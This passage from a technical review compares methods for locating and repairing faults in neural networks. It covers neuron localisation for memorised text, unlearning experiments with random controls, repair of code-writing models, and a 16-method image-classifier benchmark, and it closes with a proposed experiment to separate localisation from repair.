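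| Method | Planted neurons found | Accuracy lost on the target (points) | Accuracy lost on other passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 29.7% | 57.1 | 4.8 |
| Slimming | 19.3% | 57.8 | 6.4 |
| Exhaustive removal | 4.1% | 46.1 | 4.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.3% | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Activation | 2.1% | 29.5 | 4.7 |
| Random choice | 1.0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two tests rank the methods in almost the same order, although the planting test has a known answer and the deletion test uses passages the model memorised naturally. This agreement makes both tests more credible. The deletion test might favour the two pruning methods because they learn by turning neurons down, but the planting test gives them no such advantage.

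Exhaustive removal performs poorly even though it measures each neuron's effect directly. Chang and colleagues infer that the effects of single neurons do not reliably predict the effect of removing many together. The pruning methods probably lead because they adjust all the neurons jointly. Predicting joint effects from single neurons is also a difficulty for CARE when several neurons share a backdoor.

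No method was best at everything. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the neurons chosen by Hard Concrete lowered the score on the target passage by 57.7 points and on other passages by 14.7, a ratio of about 4 to 1. Removing those chosen by integrated gradients lowered the scores by 32.3 and 4.9 points, a ratio of nearly 7 to 1. The damage often fell on related text, such as other addresses when a postal address was deleted, or other quotations when a quotation was deleted. Either the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for similar passages, in which case no method could separate them.

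Memorised text also seems to be spread over many layers. When integrated gradients were used to choose the neurons, switching off 0.1% in each of 47 layers erased more of the target text than switching off the same total number in any single layer but one. The exception was one of the earliest layers, where the removal also badly damaged other passages. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* later compared several ways of removing memorised text, including Chang and colleagues' method, and found that most of them involve a trade-off between speed and effectiveness.

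### Removing information from a known location

Many unlearning methods change only the weights they locate as relevant to what the model should forget. *SIMU* (2025) lists several that choose weights or neurons by their gradients. It notes that their developers mostly tested them on models such as BERT and left models that generate text from left to right largely unexplored.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, added the random control that much of this work lacked. They trained two language models on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then tried to make them forget a tenth of these. They used each localisation method to choose 10% of the value vectors, and applied the same unlearning procedure to only those vectors. A model that forgets more of the target information usually also loses more of what it should keep, so comparing methods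 at a single point in the process can favour either one. The researchers therefore followed each model through the whole process and calculated the area under the curve of information forgotten against information retained, where a larger area is better.

| Value vectors chosen by | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.529 | 0.582 |
| Activation | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 |
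| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 |

Random choice came first on both models. It also produced the most forgetting when Lee and colleagues compared the methods at the point where general ability had fallen to 95% of its original level. MemFlex was designed to choose whole modules and WAGLE to choose single weights. Lee and colleagues adapted both to choose value vectors, so these figures may understate their performance.

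A poor localisation method could explain this result even if the right location would help. To rule that out, Lee and colleagues stored the information in a known location. They trained a model only on the authors it should remember, then taught it the authors it should forget while letting only a random 10% of the value vectors change. They then applied unlearning either to those vectors or to an equally large random set that had been kept fixed during the second stage of training.

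Knowing the true location made no significant difference in any of the 16 comparisons, which covered two models, four unlearning methods and two measures, with five random seeds each (every p-value was above 0.3). Five seeds cannot prove that two approaches are equal, but the average areas never differed by more than 0.007. The researchers then trained the feed-forward outputs directly to match those of the model that had never learned the information, and found that the wrong vectors could reproduce them about as well as the right ones.

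Boglioni and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in 2026 by testing whether unlearned information returns after further training. They planted personal details in models, unlearned them, and then trained each model briefly on other people's details. They then prompted each model 200 times for each of 100 unlearned email addresses. Models treated with MemFlex or with AlphaEdit, a descendant of ROME, revealed many of the addresses. Models treated with the control method, which was given the true location of the details, revealed the fewest. SimNPO performed best among the methods that were not given the location.

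These results do not directly contradict each other, since information can disappear from a model's answers but remain easy to recover from traces in the weights. But the main comparison by Boglioni and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of location. The control used a different training objective from SimNPO, and it wasn't compared with the same objective applied to an equally large random set of weights. For telephone and driving licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant to recovery as the control. The strongest evidence would come from combining the random sets of Lee and colleagues with the recovery test of Boglioni and colleagues.

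All three planting experiments put the information in randomly chosen places. A fact or harmful habit that a model acquires throughout training may be stored in weights that are also used for related tasks. In that case, the choice of where to edit could have a greater effect on side effects. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to models trained with all their parameters free to change.

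### Repairing models that write code

Models that write code make errors like the clothing classifier's, because each predicted token can usually be compared with a correct one. *Neuron Patching* (2023) introduced MINT, which defines a failure as a most probable token that differs from the correct one. MINT scores each neuron by its contribution to the output, adds a calculated correction to the highest-scoring neuron's weights, and tests the result. It repeats this with other neurons until the correct token becomes the most probable or it reaches the user's limit on patched neurons. A wrong line of code may need several repairs in succession, one for each wrong token.

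STAR, from *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025), uses activations and gradients to locate "buggy neurons", defined as neurons that are critical to a failure and also help to solve it, then calculates the changes with a formula. Hase and colleagues found that either property can occur without the other, so a method needs to test for each separately.

ASTRA, from *Mind the Gaps* (2026), repairs all the wrong tokens in one answer together. In its main example, a new release of a software library has removed an argument from a function, but the model still includes it. Where the closing bracket should come, the model gives a higher probability to a comma, which leads to another argument. ASTRA gives the model the request in four forms, finds the tokens that go wrong, and selects neurons in the late layers. It then solves one system of linear equations to find changes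 to those neurons' value vectors. Because the network's response is not linear, ASTRA observes the repaired model and solves the equations again.

Editing any active neuron can change the output for a single prompt, but the choice of neuron affects how large the edit must be. Suppose, as an invented example, that the comma has a score of 5.0 and the bracket 4.4, and that a late neuron with activation 2 feeds directly into these scores. Adding 0.2 to its weight for the bracket and subtracting 0.2 from its weight for the comma raises the bracket's score to 4.8 and lowers the comma's to 4.6. A neuron with activation 1 would need weight changes twice as large to have the same effect.

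The neurons differ in what else the change affects. If the first neuron also has activation 2 in calls where another argument should follow, the same shift of 0.8 will break every such call in which the comma led by less than 0.8. Changing a neuron that is active only for the outdated function would avoid this. To test whether localisation helps these methods, one would calculate the same kind of patch for random neurons that are active on the failing prompt, then compare how often each version breaks code that the model used to write correctly.

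## The methods compared under one protocol: repairs, side effects and cost

Developers of repair methods have mostly tested them on networks and errors they chose themselves. Apricot was tested only on CIFAR-10, GenMuNN only on handwritten digits, and DistrRep only on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. At the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in April 2026, You and colleagues presented a comparison of 16 methods under one protocol. Six adjust the whole network, mostly by further training, two repair particular layers, and eight locate neurons or weights and change only those. The comparison covers only image classifiers and includes no influence-function methods.

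### Separate data for repair, validation and testing

Some earlier studies took their repair data from the test set, which can make a method look much better than it is. Suppose a network misclassifies 200 test images, and a method uses 100 of them for the repair. It corrects 80 of those but only 5 of the other 100. Its repair rate is 42.5% across all 200 images but 5% on the images it had not used. Other studies used the test set to choose among several repaired networks, which favours a network that happens to suit those images.

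You et al. used separate images for repairing a network, choosing the best repaired version and testing it. They ran each method three times, mostly with its developers' recommended settings, after reproducing its published results. They dropped 19 of the 36 methods they had collected because they could not replicate or adapt them.

| Images | Network | Layers | Accuracy before repair | Misclassified test images |
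|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | LeNet5 | 8 | 97.90% | 105 of 5,000 |
| UTKFace (faces) | FaceNet | 11 | 90.33% | 191 of 1,976 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | VGG16 | 42 | 86.22% | 689 of 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10S (objects, some without colour) | ResNet18 | 69 | 65.54% | 3,446 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet (1,000 kinds of object) | DenseNet121 | 249 | 71.70% | 7,075 of 25,000 |

The separation was weaker on ImageNet. The researchers downloaded a trained network and took the validation images from ImageNet's training set, so the network had probably already seen them. The test images were still separate.

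### Repairs and accuracy

Whole-model methods repaired about twice as many errors as neuron-level methods and were the only group to raise accuracy on average. The accuracy changes are relative, so a gain of 0.17% would raise a network's accuracy from 86.22% to about 86.37%.

| Methods | Average repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | New errors, as a share of all test images |
|---|---|---|---|
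| Whole model (6) | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layer (2) | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Neuron (8) | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

Sixteen methods and five datasets make 80 combinations, but only 63 produced a result. In 12 of the others, the method did not suit the network or dataset, or failed to run. In the remaining five, the method lowered accuracy by more than 10%, and all five involved whole-model methods. The averages evidently leave these five out, which makes changing the whole network look safer than it was. Editable Training, which retrains a network so that later corrections disturb it less, caused such a drop on three of the five datasets.

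You et al. report that methods fixed more than 5% of the errors without losing accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases, 10 of them by whole-model methods. Their detailed results seem to contain one more such whole-model case. Averaging those results by dataset also gives a whole-model repair rate of about 17.8%, so the published summary may understate the lead of whole-model methods.

Whole-model methods can also learn from additional images, so their lead does not show that locating neurons is useless. None of the 16 methods simply continues training on randomly chosen images from the repair set. Adding that as a control would show how much of the improvement came from more training and how much from each method's way of choosing or altering images.

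GenMuNN, the only hit-spectrum method in the comparison, fixed no errors on four of the five datasets. Arachne fixed 12.70% of the errors on MNIST, 5.42% on CIFAR-10 and 0.34% on ImageNet, or about 24 of the 7,075 misclassified ImageNet images.

You et al. conclude that current methods work better on small networks. The pattern fits that conclusion, but the five networks also differ in their images, number of categories and error rates. Arachne does best on errors of one type, which this protocol did not test, and ImageNet errors can involve any of 1,000 categories. Arachne's CIFAR-10 result is close to the 7.4% of all errors that Sohn et al. reported for a different network.

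### Counting repairs and new errors on the same scale

In this comparison, the reported repair rates make sense only as percentages of the misclassified images, while the rate of new errors appears to be a percentage of all test images. The printed formula for the repair rate instead divides the number of corrected images by the number of all test images. On MNIST, that would limit the rate to 2.1%, the share of images the network gets wrong, yet Apricot's reported rate is over 70%. The changes in accuracy are consistent with measuring new errors against all test images.

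A repair can look far better than it is when the rates of fixed and new faults have different denominators. You et al. report that Editable Training fixed 36.49% of faults and introduced 12.39% new ones, a ratio of about three to one. The figures evidently come from CIFAR-10S, where the model misclassified 3,446 of 10,000 test images before the repair. The first rate is a share of those 3,446 images and the second a share of all 10,000, so the method corrected about 1,257 images and broke about 1,239, leaving accuracy almost unchanged.

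The formula for robustness has a similar problem. The researchers altered images slightly to mislead each network and recorded how often this attack succeeded. The formula counts an attack only if the network classified the original image correctly, then divides the total by the number of test images. The success rate therefore cannot exceed the network's accuracy, but one network with an accuracy of 71.70% on ImageNet has a reported rate of 83.60%. The rates can still help to compare repairs, but they may partly reflect changes in ordinary accuracy.

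### I-REPAIR, CARE, INNER and VERE

*VeRe* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses formal verification, which calculates what a network can do over a whole range of values instead of trying examples. It calculates how much repairing each neuron could help, then optimises the parameters of the neurons it selects. It simplifies the calculation with linear relaxation, which encloses each non-linear function between straight lines. For example, if the input to a ReLU neuron lies between −1 and 3, its activation cannot rise above the straight line that runs from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3. Passing such bounds through the later layers gives limits on the network's output.

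Bounds cover many possible changes to a neuron, whereas a gradient describes only tiny ones and CARE holds a neuron at one value. But bounds can include outputs the network could never produce. In the ReLU example, the upper line allows an activation of 0.75 when the sum is 0, although the true activation is 0. A neuron can therefore look more useful for a repair than it is, particularly if the errors build up over many layers.

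In Ma, Yang and colleagues' own tests, VERE reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from 98.47% to 0.38% on average, with an average performance loss of 0.9%. It also repaired all 36 networks that broke safety rules. In the ICSE comparison, its repair rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 errors was only 0.53%. It could not run on the other four datasets because it supports only fully connected layers with equal numbers of inputs and outputs.

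The next table converts the CIFAR-10 results of three methods into numbers of images. Before the repairs, 4,311 predictions were correct.

| Method | Repair rate | Errors corrected (of 689) | New errors | Break rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-REPAIR | 19.59% | 135 | 368 | 8.5% | 36 min |
| INNER | 8.85% | 61 | 68 | 1.6% | 13 min |
| VERE | 0.53% | 4 | 3 | 0.1% | 4 min |

I-REPAIR corrected the most images but introduced almost three new errors for each one it corrected. INNER introduced roughly as many errors as it corrected, and VERE changed hardly anything. CARE lowered accuracy on the same network from 86.22% to 86.03%, a net loss of about ten images.

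INNER did worse on MNIST, where it corrected about 23 of the 105 misread digits, a repair rate of 21.90%, but misread about 88 others, which the repair rate doesn't count. Its repair rate also varied more between runs on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for I-REPAIR.

To compare methods across datasets, You and colleagues used statistical tests to sort them into lettered groups, with "a" the best. Methods share a letter if the tests found no significant difference between them. The letters show the order of the methods but not the size of the differences, and VERE's letters come from one dataset.

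| Method | Accuracy | Repair rate | Few new errors | Robustness | Fairness | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-REPAIR | g, h | b | g | b | f | c |
| CARE | f | c | d | b | b | d, e |
| INNER | g, h | b | g | b, c, e | a | c |
| VERE | d | g | b | d | not tested | b |

The researchers measured unfairness between two groups of images, such as faces of different races, by averaging the differences in their true positive rates and false positive rates. INNER reduced this measure by 34% on UTKFace and 8% on CIFAR-10S, the largest improvements of any method. You et al. attribute this to INNER aligning the internal features of failures with normal ones. I-REPAIR increased unfairness by 9% on UTKFace and reduced it by 1% on CIFAR-10S.

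Robustness varied more between datasets. INNER reduced the success of attacks by 11% on CIFAR-10 but increased it by 23% on MNIST, where almost every attack then succeeded. On CIFAR-10, I-REPAIR reduced attack success by 22%, while VERE increased it by about 1%. HUDD, a whole-model method that groups failures by their internal heat maps and retrains on similar images, had some of the best accuracy gains but made the network less robust on every dataset.

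Some side effects of a repair can be reduced afterwards without locating the faults more accurately. You et al. combined the original network with the repaired one, for instance by averaging their confidence in each category. In their main example, Apricot on UTKFace, this reduced new errors, unfairness and the success of attacks while keeping accuracy relatively high. The user must run both networks for every prediction.

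### Running time

Repairing only selected neurons often took no less time than changing the whole network. On CIFAR-10, FSGMix, which trains the whole network a little further on mixed and altered images, took 13 minutes, about as long as INNER, which repairs only selected neurons. On ImageNet, INNER took about 2 hours, Arachne 8, CARE 65 and I-REPAIR 145. HUDD, which also changes the whole network, took 12 hours, and FSGMix took 26.

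The slowest repairs were also whole-model ones. Apricot trains about 20 additional networks and took 227 hours on CIFAR-10, while Editable Training took 323 hours on CIFAR-10S. These figures do not separate the time spent finding neurons from the time spent changing them. A method can rank weights quickly but repair them slowly, as when it selects weights by gradient and then runs a long search for their new values.

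### Trade-offs between the families

The table below compares the four main ways of scoring parts of a network. An asterisk marks results that You et al. measured; the other entries come from the definitions and experiments described earlier. The running times include both localisation and repair.

| Family | What it scores | Data and access needed | Computation | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
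| Counting | How often a neuron is active in failures and successes | Negative and positive inputs; activations | One forward pass per input for the counts; 2 to 52 hours for GenMuNN* | Depends on a threshold and cannot separate neurons that are active together; GenMuNN fixed nothing on four datasets* |
| Gradient | How fast the loss or an output changes with an activation or weight | Negative inputs, usually positive ones too; weights and gradients | One forward and one backward pass per input; 1 minute to 8 hours for Arachne*, 10 minutes to 145 hours for I-REPAIR* | Describes only small changes and can miss inactive neurons; I-REPAIR broke more CIFAR-10 predictions than it corrected* |
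| Influence | How the weights or a prediction would change if a training example had less weight | Training data, the inputs to explain, weights and gradients | Gradients for many training examples, and an approximate inverse Hessian | Estimates often disagree with retraining, and the division among weights depends on the choice of parameters |
| Intervention | What changes when someone sets, removes or replaces an activation or weight | Inputs that show the failure; the ability to change the network while it runs | At least one forward pass per input for each part tested; 4 minutes to 65 hours for CARE* | Testing parts one at a time misses joint effects, and results depend on the value chosen |

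INNER uses a probe and VERE uses bounds, so neither fits neatly into one family. Some methods combine families. For example, attribution patching uses gradients to choose components for an exact intervention.

### A poor ranking or a poor repair

The ICSE comparison cannot show which family locates faults best, because it tested each method's ranking together with that method's own way of changing the network. A method that repairs few errors may have chosen the wrong neurons, or it may have chosen good ones and failed to find better weights for them.

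On the four datasets where GenMuNN fixed no errors, it also introduced none, so it evidently left the test predictions unchanged. You et al. note that it strictly limits how far it alters the weights. The result is therefore almost no evidence about the quality of its ranking, since even a perfect ranking could not have corrected an error if the step that alters the weights never changed a prediction.

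The same problem arises with Arachne and I-REPAIR, which do change predictions. Both use gradients to choose weights, but Arachne then searches for new values while I-REPAIR tunes them by backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, I-REPAIR corrected 19.59% of the errors and Arachne 5.42%. Averaged over the datasets, I-REPAIR created new errors on 4.05% of test images and Arachne on 0.48%. These gaps seem to reflect how aggressively each method changes the weights more than how well it locates faults, and You and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to the repair step. But the two methods also choose weights differently, so their results cannot show whether location or repair is responsible.

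An invented example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Suppose that researchers cross three ways of choosing neurons with two repair procedures and measure repair rates at the same break rate:

| Neurons chosen by | Cautious search | Gradient tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1% | 15% |
| Gradient | 3% | 17% |
| Intervention | 4% | 18% |

In both columns, intervention is the best way to choose neurons. But if one paper combined intervention with the cautious search and another combined gradients with tuning, their repair rates would be 4% and 17% respectively. A reader who saw only those two results would probably conclude that gradients locate faults much better.

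### An experiment to separate the two steps

A fair test would use the same repair procedure for every localisation method. Researchers could take one network and one set of errors, and rank the network's weights separately by hit spectra, gradients, influence and intervention. A method that ranks neurons would need a fixed rule for choosing among their weights. Researchers would then select the same number of weights from each ranking, because the experiments with RepTran showed that this number can matter more than the scores. Each repair would start from the same trained network, with the same limits on time and on the size of the changes.

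Random choice would need two versions. One would draw weights from the whole network, and the other would draw as many weights from each layer as the method under test selects there. Another control would let the repair change every weight. Researchers would also need to draw many random sets, since a single set could be unusually good or bad.

Comparing repair rates alone would favour drastic changes and hide their effect on overall accuracy. In the 2019 Arachne experiments, Sohn and colleagues corrected more of the targeted images with their full localisation than with gradients alone, but overall accuracy was higher with gradients alone. Under a shared protocol, researchers could vary how far each repair goes and compare the methods at equal break rates, much as Lee and colleagues followed their language models through the whole unlearning process.

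The test would also need enough errors. For a repair rate near 10%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points with the 105 misclassified images on MNIST, about 1 point with the 689 on CIFAR-10, and about 0.4 points with the 7,075 on ImageNet. Sensible rankings may differ by only a few points, so they could easily come out in the wrong order on a small test set. Repeating the experiment on separately trained networks would show whether the order depends on the particular network.

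If no ranking did better than random choice, the rankings might all be wrong, or the repair procedure might work equally well anywhere. Planting an error at a known location, as Lee and colleagues did for unlearning, would help distinguish these explanations. Repeating the experiment with a second repair procedure would show whether the best ranking stays the same.

Sun and colleagues, with CARE, and Sun, Chen and colleagues, with SHARPEN, have already done parts of this experiment. Each team tried several selections of neurons while keeping the search fixed. Their results show that a ranking can help with backdoors, but neither team compared the four families on ordinary wrong predictions.

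For ordinary program code, *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) comes closer to the full design. It tests every combination of six fault localisation methods and three repair models on two benchmarks, within one framework. The localisation methods did not consistently increase the number of successful repairs, although they guided the early search and often reduced the work of repair. Accurate locations greatly reduced the amount of text the repair models had to process, but finding them often required processing more text than this saved. An experiment on neural networks should likewise count localisation time as part of repair time.
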